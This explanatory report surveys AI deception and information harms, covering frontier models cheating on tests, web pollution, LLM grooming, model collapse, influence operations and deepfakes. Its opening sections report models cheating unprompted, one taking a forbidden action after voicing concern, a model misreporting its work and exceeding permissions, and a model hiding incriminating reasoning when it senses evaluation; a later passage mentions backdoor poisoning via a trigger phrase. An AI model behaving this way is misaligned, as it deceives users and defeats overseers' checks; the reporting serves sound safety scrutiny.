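AISI, the British institute, tested five leading models on hacking exercises and looked at whether they admitted to cheating. All five cheated without being prompted to. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when testers asked afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a forbidden action and then took it anyway. AISI used another model to search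 the records for cheating, and that model may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

CheatBench, a test that the Center for AI Safety published in autumn 2026, produced much higher rates than Gray Swan's. Opus 5.5 was again one of the most honest models, but it cheated 11 per cent of the time. The next best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39 per cent of the time, and Grok 78 per cent. Claude did far better than Grok on both tests, so they seem to measure a real difference between the models, but the percentages depend on how tempting the testers made the shortcuts. Mazeika says that a simple instruction like "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating.

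### The model OpenAI held back

Companies run similar tests before they release a model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its users and developers intend, showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking with the user.

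OpenAI had been trying to fix a different fault, "model laziness", which means stopping before a job is finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at avoiding it. An agent that tries to get past every obstacle will sometimes bypass a deliberate restriction, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within limits.

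The decision is good evidence that at least one company can catch deception in its tests and will delay a product because of the results, but it doesn't show much about how often the model deceived anyone. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* notes that the model did worse on two safety evaluations, which the reports didn't name. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, came top in Gray Swan's test, so the company seems to have largely fixed the problem, at least in the situations that Gray Swan tested.

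A low score could also mean that the model had recognised the test. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated and could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. Tests can therefore make cheating look rarer than it is in everyday work if the model behaves well because it has noticed the test, or more common if the scenario offers a tempting shortcut.

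### Rates in ordinary use

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published deception rates for a large set of conversations that it described as representative of real ChatGPT traffic. It found deception in 4.8 per cent of answers from its earlier reasoning model, o3, and 2.1 per cent of those from GPT-5's reasoning version. OpenAI's definition of deception included falsely claiming to have finished a task.

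It also ran a test designed to draw out misleading answers, in which it asked the models about images it had left out. The older model, o3, gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9 per cent of the time. In something like normal use, o3 misled people much less often, in about one answer in 20. Gray Swan's and CheatBench's rates probably also overstate how often people meet deception in ordinary work, though nobody knows by how much.

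OpenAI was measuring its own products, and outsiders can't check the figures because they don't have the conversations. Those models are also more than a year old, and agents now do much longer jobs, which give them more chances to misreport something. Even at 2.1 per cent, a person who received 50 such answers a week would get about one that was deceptive, usually with nothing to distinguish it from the others.

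## Whether AI is polluting the sources people rely on

A chatbot's false answer usually affects only the person who asked. If it ends up on the web, though, other chatbots can cite it and developers can train new models on it. The people most worried about online information think this loop is already spoiling the web, and researchers can now measure parts of it.

### How much text AI writes

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, checked 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies part of the web several times a year. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text written or edited by AI. The share was close to zero before 2022, and since January 2025 it has grown by about 8 percentage points a year.

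Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages it flags isn't the true share. Suppose a detector catches a fraction *s* of AI pages and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of human ones. If the true share of AI pages is *p*, the detector flags a share *q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), which rearranges to

*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

Visokay and colleagues estimated *f* from pages that people almost certainly wrote, because they were archived before ChatGPT existed. They estimated *s* from collections of texts whose origin they knew. They let both numbers vary, for example by language.

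Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33 per cent for English pages only, although both teams used Common Crawl and the same detector, Open Pangram.

Detector errors probably don't explain the gap. Pew Research Center found that its detector flagged about 1 per cent of pages older than ChatGPT. With *q* = 0.10, *f* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.33, the formula gives an *s* of about 0.28, so Pew's detector would have had to miss more than 70 per cent of AI pages to account for the gap. The two teams more likely counted different things. Pew set its threshold to match a commercial detector that flagged very few old pages, while Visokay and colleagues also counted AI-edited pages and left out very short pages. AI has therefore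 been involved in writing between a tenth and a third of English pages, depending on how much involvement counts.

Most of those pages are old, and the share is higher among new ones. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, estimates that AI mainly wrote 49.9 per cent of the English articles published in the first quarter of 2026. Graphite ran 55,400 articles through three detectors, each of which wrongly flagged under 2 per cent of articles from before ChatGPT. It didn't test the detectors on AI drafts that people had edited. AI's share of new articles has stayed near 50 per cent since early 2025, but its share of the whole web can keep rising because the proportion of AI text is much higher in new articles than in old pages.

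### What people see

The pages people visit most contain less AI text. Visokay and colleagues grouped sites by centrality, a measure of how many important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages on the few hundred most central sites, such as those of the Internet Archive and the European Union. It appeared on 27.5 per cent of pages on the least central sites, which include those of a Louisville dog-walking service and a French roofer. The figure was 5.8 per cent on American government sites. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 articles from American newspapers in summer 2025, in which about 9 per cent showed AI use, mostly in small local papers.

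Search engines filter out some AI-written articles. Graphite says that these articles largely don't appear in Google or ChatGPT. That may be too optimistic about chatbots, since *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that about 16 per cent of 19,154 sources cited by AI search engines were AI-generated. Most came from a long list of minor sites, each cited only once or twice.

The difference between publishing and reaching an audience is clearest in music. Deezer, a French streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-made tracks a day, more than half of its uploads, according to The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter*. But in spring 2026, when AI tracks were 44 per cent of uploads, they accounted for less than 3 per cent of listening, and Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that Deezer considered most of those plays fraudulent, probably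 the work of bots. Deezer says its detector misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000, according to Clubic's *Musique générée par IA*.

Real listeners do come across fully AI-made music without knowing. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74 per cent of streaming users think they have none in their playlists, while 57 per cent of about 53,000 people who had just moved to Deezer from other services did have some. The two figures come from different groups.

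AI text reaches readers on LinkedIn. The Straits Times' *AI writes almost half of LinkedIn posts despite slop crackdown* reports that about 40 per cent of posts between May and October 2026 were entirely AI-generated. The figure comes from the detection company GPTZero, which counted more than 10 million posts that users of its browser extension had seen. People who install an AI detector may see different posts from other LinkedIn users. LinkedIn says that since April it has cut views of what it calls "AI slop" by around 40 per cent.

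Good estimates for images and video are much harder to find. In 2025 Kapwing, a company that makes video-editing software, opened a new YouTube account and found that 104 of the first 500 short videos YouTube showed it were AI-made. The test used one account with no viewing history, so it is weak evidence of what established users see.

AI text isn't necessarily false. FlowingData's *estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) quotes a study that classed about 35 per cent of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. As AI text increased, pages became more similar in meaning and more cheerful in tone, but the researchers found no significant evidence that they became less accurate. The volume of AI content is well measured, but the claim that it makes the web less accurate is still mostly unsupported.

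### LLM grooming and the Pravda network

LLM grooming is a deliberate way to pollute the web. It means publishing material in bulk so that chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), will absorb or cite it. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by the researchers who coined the term, uses the Pravda network as its example. The network is a large collection of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages.

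The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but hardly anyone seems to read them. The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. A journalist at the German broadcaster NDR found that 80 per cent of the sources on the German version were channels on the messaging app Telegram, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. Because the network publishes so much for so few people, its intended audience may well be machines, but that is an inference about motive.

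Such material could reach a chatbot's answers in two ways. Developers might include it in the text they train a model on, which would affect its weights. Or the chatbot might search the web when someone asks a question, find a Pravda page and use it. The second way is faster, and a developer can stop it by blocking the site.

*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025), a NewsGuard report, reported that chatbots repeated the Moscow network's stories a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, tested the claim and found far less repetition. Two later tests looked at a wider range of Russian sources. One, by the British think tank Demos, appears in Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, and the other, for a NATO research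 centre in Riga, appears in *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026).

| Test | Questions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network, put to ten chatbots | 33% of answers repeated the story, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, each asked 32 times across four chatbots (416 answers) | 5% repeated the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site |
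| Demos, 2026 | 50 stories from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions, put to five models | 16.6% could have helped to spread the story, and 52% rejected it |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, 2026 | Questions about Latvia's election, put to four AI assistants (18,263 answers) | Sources tied to hostile states appeared in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones |

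The first two results differ partly because they are based on different questions. NewsGuard's audits include leading questions. Alyukov and colleagues used five of NewsGuard's questions, five about details that only Pravda sites had covered, and three about well-known false claims. All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site were responses to the first two groups of questions. Only four used the link to support a false claim.

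The studies may also have scored answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard counted some answers as repeating a claim even though the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard did have a separate category for debunking, but it didn't publish all its questions or its scoring scheme, so outsiders can't check whether this happened. The results also depend on which chatbots were tested. Gemini repeated false claims in 13.5 per cent of its answers in the Harvard study, well above the average, and NewsGuard tested six more chatbots than Alyukov and colleagues did.

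Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to "data voids", topics that reliable sources hardly cover. If someone asks about an alleged biological laboratory in Armenia and only Pravda sites have written about it, a chatbot that searches the web will find those sites. They conclude that uneven information is a bigger problem than foreign manipulation.

I don't think grooming and data voids compete as explanations as much as that suggests. A propagandist who invents a story creates a void, because nobody else has written about it, and then fills it. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to show up in answers to all kinds of questions, but a network like Pravda would gain most on the obscure topics where they found it. They do acknowledge that people can create data voids deliberately.

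The Latvian study fits neither explanation well. Russian sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so a lack of reliable coverage can't be the main reason they were cited. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 per cent of the citations of hostile-state sources, and most of the rest went to Russian state media and institutions that operate openly. The share didn't rise before the election, as it probably would have during a campaign to influence the assistants. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the citations to the way the assistants choose sources in Russian, and found a similar pattern in Sweden. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified the sources as state-backed.

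There is better evidence that open state media have affected models through training. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a 2026 *Nature* paper, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in a large public training set matched material coordinated by the Chinese state, about 41 times the share that matched Chinese Wikipedia. They then trained an open-weight model further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. Commercial models also described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, but their developers don't publish the training data, so the cause there is an inference.

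Centrum.cz also mentions a finding that 250 documents are enough to get something into a model of any size. In that experiment, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute used the documents to teach models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Teaching a model a false belief that thousands of other documents contradict is likely to be harder.

The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* gives a rough estimate of at least 500,000 Russian-influenced chatbot answers about Ukraine a month in the European Union, or about one for every 900 inhabitants. The group assumed that each person who uses chatbots for news does so once a month, which is surely too low. But it also assumed that 18 per cent of answers about Ukraine were Russian-influenced, a rate that comes from researchers' test questions and may be too high for ordinary ones. The tests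 show that Russian sources reach chatbot answers, but none measured whether readers believed what they read.

### Model collapse

Some researchers fear that even ordinary AI text will damage future models. Models trained on the output of earlier models can lose quality, a problem called model collapse, and rare information disappears first.

Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a particular rare disease, and a developer trains a model on 1,000 documents chosen at random. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If none does, the model learns nothing about the disease and won't write about it, so a second model trained only on the first one's output can't learn about it either. Each generation loses a few more rare topics this way, and common ones take up more of the output. A bigger sample slows the process, because the chance of missing the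 disease in 10,000 documents is only about 1 in 22,000.

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that language models can degrade when trained on AI-generated text. They trained successive generations of a small model, each on the output of the one before, and gave each the opening of a passage about medieval church architecture. The ninth continued it with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

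Critics replied that nobody trains models this way, because developers add AI text to human text and don't throw the human text away. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out the difference in 2024 for a very simple kind of model, one that fits a straight line to data. If each generation's output replaces the old data, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the first model's error. If developers keep all the old data and add to it, the error is

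1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

times the first model's error, which never exceeds about 1.64 however many generations there are. New output has less and less influence as the pile of data grows.

Recent papers mostly agree that keeping real data in the training mix prevents model collapse, in which models get steadily worse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when the training data contain no real examples, and a high enough proportion of real data as critical for stability. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1 per cent of real data makes a difference. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a more worrying proof that as little as 0.1 per cent of AI-made data can stop a model from improving. These results are compatible, because a model can stop improving as its developer adds data without getting steadily worse.

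Developers can also check AI text before they train on it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method in which a strong checker supplies verified answers to AI-written questions. Each round starts again from the same base model and trains it on all the verified data so far. The checker adds information that the model lacked, so the model no longer learns only from its own output.

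Researchers have measured model collapse in the laboratory, but for commercial models it remains a fear. Those models have improved a great deal while AI's share of the web rose from almost nothing to about a quarter. The danger is greater for rare subjects and small languages, where there may be little human-written text to keep in the training data.

### Research papers and opinion surveys

Scientists rely on some sources that only a few volunteers check, or that no one checks. In October 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, limited each author to two new papers a month, citing AI as the reason. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education. Limiting each author won't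 do much to slow the growth if it comes from more people submitting.

Publishing more papers doesn't necessarily make them worse, but a fabricated reference is a clear sign that nobody checked it. *The Lancet* published a study that searched 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to work that doesn't exist. According to ChatAI, one paper in 2,828 had a fake reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026, a tenfold rise to about 0.4 per cent of papers. *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'* reports that another study found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint sites in 2025.

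Fake references produced by AI have been counted, and each one is easy to confirm because a reader can search for the work and fail to find it. These counts can't show how often AI has invented a result or misdescribed a real paper, which is much harder to spot. In May 2026 arXiv announced penalties for every listed author of a paper that clearly contains unchecked AI output, according to Economist Writing Every Day.

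Opinion surveys have a similar weakness, because many of them pay people to answer questions online. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that filled in surveys while posing as a person. It passed 99.8 per cent of the checks that researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents, and it cost about five cents a survey. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to change the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 American election.

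A few fake responses can change the result of a close poll. If 1,500 people answer and one candidate leads by one percentage point, the lead is 15 people, so 16 fake responses for the other side would reverse it. Westwood showed that this could happen, but harm to real polls is an inference, because agents that pass the checks go undetected. If such agents are common, they could also have distorted some of the persuasion experiments, which relied on paid online participants.

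### Visits and income that publishers lose

News sites and reference works earn much of their money from visitors, and AI summaries give people less reason to visit. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that AI answers spread very quickly in 2025, based on 24,000 Google searches in 243 countries. In March 2025, Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults, who clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of results pages with an AI summary and 15 per cent of those without one. Google may show summaries mainly for questions that need no further reading, so the summaries might not have caused all of that difference.

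Visits from Google search to news sites tracked by Chartbeat fell by about a third in the year to November 2025, according to the Reuters Institute. Publishers' income is harder to measure because they rarely release the figures. Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone*, said in a lawsuit against Google that its income from shopping links had fallen by more than a third from its peak. It blamed the decline in search traffic, though as the plaintiff it has an incentive to give the highest plausible figure for its losses.

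Two other studies suggest that the effects are uneven. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) compared 10,922 readers who had AI answers with 26,639 who didn't. A slightly smaller share of those with AI answers opened an article on a widely shared topic (35.1 per cent against 36.9). But 55.4 per cent of them came across such a topic in either an article or an AI answer, so more people saw the news even though publishers gained no readers.

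Some sites even gain from AI search summaries. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang and Cui (2026) used Reddit's adult communities as a comparison group because Google's AI summaries don't cite them. The summaries raised daily comments in the other communities by 12 per cent. Google's later AI Mode, which lets people keep asking questions without leaving the search page, removed most of the gain for posts based on personal experience.

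The lost visits have been measured, and it is reasonable to infer that AI caused some of them. Enough newsrooms could close to leave chatbots short of reliable reporting, which would make the data voids worse, but this is still only a fear.

### The liar's dividend

When people know that fakes exist, liars can more easily dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for this advantage. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at an airport was AI-made. The photograph was real, and many other people had filmed the same crowd.

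Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured the effect in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. People saw reports of real political scandals, some followed by the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back a modest amount of support when people read about the scandal, but had little effect when they saw it on video. The experiments took place before anyone could make convincing video from a typed description, so video may now offer less protection against such claims.

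Suspicion also falls on people who have done nothing wrong. Visokay and colleagues describe how the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026, days after the award, because a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI, and the organisers hadn't reached a conclusion when the paper was written. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of human writing, about ten in every thousand honest authors would come under suspicion, and most would find it hard to prove they wrote the work themselves.

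## Campaigns, elections, wars and fraud

Governments, campaigners and criminals use AI to deceive people, though most AI text and pictures on the web have other purposes. Enough cases have come to light to compare what these groups made with how many people it reached.

### A fake research centre and seven fake journalists

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran, for running influence operations. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*, the Russian group ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports for it, apparently without knowing who employed them.

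One of the group's hoaxes took place in Peru. WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators said they posed as a regional education authority. They got some schools to organise activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish outlet covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

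OpenAI rates how far operations have spread on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. It gave this one a 5, its highest rating so far, because politicians in several countries had probably commented on the operation's claims.

AI contributed little to that result. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and making fake material was a small part of the work. They also asked it to find events they could take credit for. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that internal reports exaggerated the results with misleading calculations. The operators' claims are therefore poor evidence of impact, for the same reason that Putin's informants were unreliable sources on Ukraine.

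The Iranian group used AI for more of its output. It invented seven journalists with American or other Western identities, polished their articles with ChatGPT and pitched them to editors. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* (2026) reports that almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, with more appearing after the US-Iran war began. The group also generated batches of political comments for social media, but OpenAI found little evidence that these attracted much engagement.

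Planted articles had also done better than fake accounts in an earlier operation from China. The operators placed long articles criticising the United States in Latin American media, perhaps by paying for them, and OpenAI rated these articles level 4. The operation's social media accounts had few followers, and their posts got minimal engagement. Another Russian front, the International Burke Institute, built a convincing website and claimed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. Most of the institute's posts had few views, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, and OpenAI rated it at the low end of level 3.

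Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, predicted this pattern when he told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps such groups write more and translate better, but not with their main problem, which is getting the material in front of people in a credible way. The operations that spread furthest used an audience that a newspaper or a school had already built.

OpenAI sees only what people do with its own products, and a careful operator could run an open-weight model privately. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, has a wider view. According to the European Strategic Autonomy Monitor (2026), the EEAS documented 540 incidents of foreign manipulation in 2025, across about 10,500 social media channels and websites. Of these incidents, 27 per cent involved AI-made content such as synthetic audio. The true share may be higher, because AI-written text is harder to spot than a cloned voice.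 The figure also doesn't measure how many people saw the content.

### Seventy-eight deepfakes and the sceptics

Before the 2024 elections, many people expected deepfakes, realistic AI-made images or recordings of things that never happened, to mislead voters on a large scale. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan examined every case in a database that *WIRED* compiled from that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to speak to voters.

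For each deceptive case, they estimated what it would have cost to make a similar fake without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or a video editor. The estimate was never more than a few hundred dollars. Simpler tricks, such as slowing a recording down or cutting out the word "not", were also more common. The News Literacy Project, which tracked false claims about the American election, found these "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-made ones.

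The best-known deepfake of that year was a phone message that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that it took 20 minutes and one dollar to make. The consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the tactic.

The database is limited to fakes that journalists noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a separate list covering a longer period had only 133 entries, but both lists would miss a fake that fooled everyone. The cost comparison is also more convincing for one fake than for thousands, since a few hundred dollars per video is trivial for one video but a serious expense for 10,000 different ones.

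Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, explain why even 10,000 might not matter much. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A false message has no effect unless people see it.
2. People's attention is limited, and during an election they already receive more messages than they can take in.
3. Those who want false stories that suit their views can already find plenty.
4. So making false stories cheaper to produce adds to the supply without adding much to what people see or believe.

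On this view, demand and distribution limit the influence of false content. People look for stories that fit what they already think, and false content reaches mostly a narrow group with strong reasons to seek it out. Simon and Altay also doubt that repetition would overcome these limits. In one experiment they cite, about 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. The experiment did not test conversations with a chatbot, which researchers have studied almost entirely with paid participants.

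*Generative Propaganda (2025)* disagrees with both of these accounts of what holds deepfakes back. It found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because a hidden fake could damage their reputation or land them in court. If that is right, this restraint could weaken quickly once hidden fakes became normal.

### The 2025 and 2026 elections

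In 2025, operators probably based in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts in German before Germany's election. According to CISO2CISO, the operators supported the far-right AfD party on Telegram and X, and the Pravda network repeated their material.

The American midterms of November 2026 were a much bigger test, because ordinary campaigns used AI too. PolitiFact mentions a November 2025 study in which campaigns were still wary of how the press and public would react. By mid-2026 they were becoming less cautious, partly because the Trump administration had been routinely using AI images in its communication.

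The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made adverts in the 2024 campaigns. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by 11 October 2026 the project had found 220 such adverts and more than $137 million in spending. Over 70 per cent of the adverts didn't disclose that they used AI. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (NHPR, 2026) gives a final estimate of at least $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

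These are minimum figures. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that its staff identify AI adverts from disclaimers, press reports and visible signs, so they miss discreet uses. They also count any advert made partly with AI, even if it only replaced stock footage of a handshake, so the $187 million does not measure spending on deceptive adverts. Some of the adverts were deceptive, however. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for senator in Texas, ran one in which an AI version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented speech about God and gender.

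More than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists told NHPR that the adverts hadn't been memorable or decisive, partly because so many were absurd. One showed leading Democrats in bronze armour inside a Trojan horse. This is weak evidence that the adverts failed, since the president's party usually loses ground in midterms and nobody reported testing them in an experiment. Paxton won the Republican primary after an advert showed his rival dancing with a Democrat, then lost to Talarico in November.

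Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) covers fake celebrity videos that American intelligence attributed to Russia. The best-documented foreign case again involved Talarico. On 20 October, a month-old X account with few followers posted two videos that falsely accused him of sexual assault, one presented as a former student's confession. Several research groups attributed the videos to Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for staged videos.

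KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that 15 accounts, which Darren Linvill of Clemson University identified as bots, shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings reposted one of the videos, and it had roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours. X then suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two deleted their posts. IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026) reports that one post passed 1.3 million views and that copies of the fakes were still circulating a week later.

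Views include bots, repeat visits and people who can't vote in Texas, so far fewer than 1.3 million Texas voters may have seen the video. Talarico won, but the video may still have lost him votes. According to Linvill, Storm-1516 typically films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces. Most of the video's audience came through the three large accounts.

According to Steinfeld's *Russland unter Verdacht*, X said in mid-October that it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts linked to suspected campaigns from Russia, Iran and China. That figure shows how much effort went into these campaigns but not how much influence they had.

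### How the demand argument held up

The midterms were a fair test of the sceptics' argument because the amount of AI-made political material had risen so much in two years. If production cost had been what held false information back, strategists should have seen the effects of such a large rise, but they reported very few. The influence operations also fit the argument, since those that reached people did so through existing outlets and popular accounts.

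The part of the argument about reputation has held up less well. Simon and Altay expect trusted sources to avoid misleading people with AI, because exposure would ruin them. That may be true of news organisations, but Paxton's campaign released fabricated footage of an opponent under its own name, and supporters apparently didn't mind enough to stop it. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, worries about indirect effects, such as candidates spending their time on rebuttals and voters deciding not to believe anything. Neither effect would show up clearly in election results.

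Simon and Altay also say that AI can do little to make a source seem more trustworthy. But it can help someone impersonate a source that people already trust. A fake newscast about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio, used the name and photograph of one of his former interns, who told the Associated Press that the claims attributed to her were false.

### Swarms that could build their own audience

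Some researchers think AI will soon solve the distribution problem too. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) describes swarms of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, and work towards a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's reactions, operate on several platforms and need little human oversight.

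People ran Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign by hand. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that human operators could manage only a limited number of accounts and test a limited number of messages. An AI swarm could join thousands of online communities, learn their slang, win followers over months and test millions of small variations to find out what spreads. Older detection methods look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, so they could miss a swarm whose accounts behave differently.

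A swarm also wouldn't need arguments to persuade people. People judge what is normal partly by what others around them seem to think, so several hundred apparently independent neighbours who all doubt the local vote count might be more effective than one excellent article. In terms of the demand argument, the swarm would be trying to create demand by making a belief look popular.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others. The OpenAI agents that organised themselves through a message board showed that large numbers of agents can coordinate without being told to. Chatbots are persuasive one to one. But there is no public record of a swarm operating undetected in a real community for months and changing its members' opinions. Storm-1516 was still using 15 simple bots and a few popular accounts in October 2026. A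 successful swarm would be hard to notice, so the lack of known cases is less reassuring than it would be for deepfakes, which leave a video behind.

Schroeder and colleagues also warn about harassment, and the demand argument offers little reassurance about it. A journalist who receives thousands of abusive messages from different accounts will read at least some because they arrive in the journalist's inbox, and the messages can do harm even if the journalist neither wants nor believes them. The attackers need to reach only one person, and they succeed if that person stops writing.

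Their proposed defences focus on how accounts behave. Platforms would continuously scan for improbable coordination, and outsiders would audit the results, so nobody would have to rule on whether each post was true. They expect this to make swarms more expensive to run and more likely to be discovered, but not to stop them all. They also doubt that platforms will do it voluntarily, because fake accounts raise the activity figures that their advertising income depends on.

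### Pictures from the Iran war

Simon and Altay say that extra supply matters only when demand is unmet or supply is limited. That fits the first hours after a missile strike, when millions of people want to see what happened and very little real footage exists.

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, *The New York Times* identified more than 100 different AI-made images and videos about the war in roughly the first two weeks. The count includes only fakes that reporters found and could recognise. Better figures on reach come from the shorter war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, when the BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify, found that the three most-viewed fake videos had over 100 million views in total. That is more than 100 times the Talarico video's first-day views, though over a longer period and on several platforms.

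These views don't show how many people came to believe something false. Iran did fire missiles at Tel Aviv, so someone who believed an invented video of a burning tower there was wrong about the tower but right about the attack. The damage is greater when the whole event is invented, such as the sinking of a ship, or when a fake leads people to misjudge who is winning.

Corrections tend to come late. X took most of a day to act against the Talarico video, and tracing a clip from a war zone can take longer. AI isn't essential here either, since Kapoor and Narayanan note that people have long used old footage and even video game clips for the same purpose. But an AI video can show whatever its maker wants without relying on existing footage, and others can't expose it by finding the original, as they can with old footage.

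### Fraud

The sceptics exempt fraud from their argument. Four of the 78 cases from 2024 were financial scams that used deepfakes of politicians. Kapoor and Narayanan set them aside because better fakes could make scams more convincing, and because platforms already have other ways of dealing with scammers.

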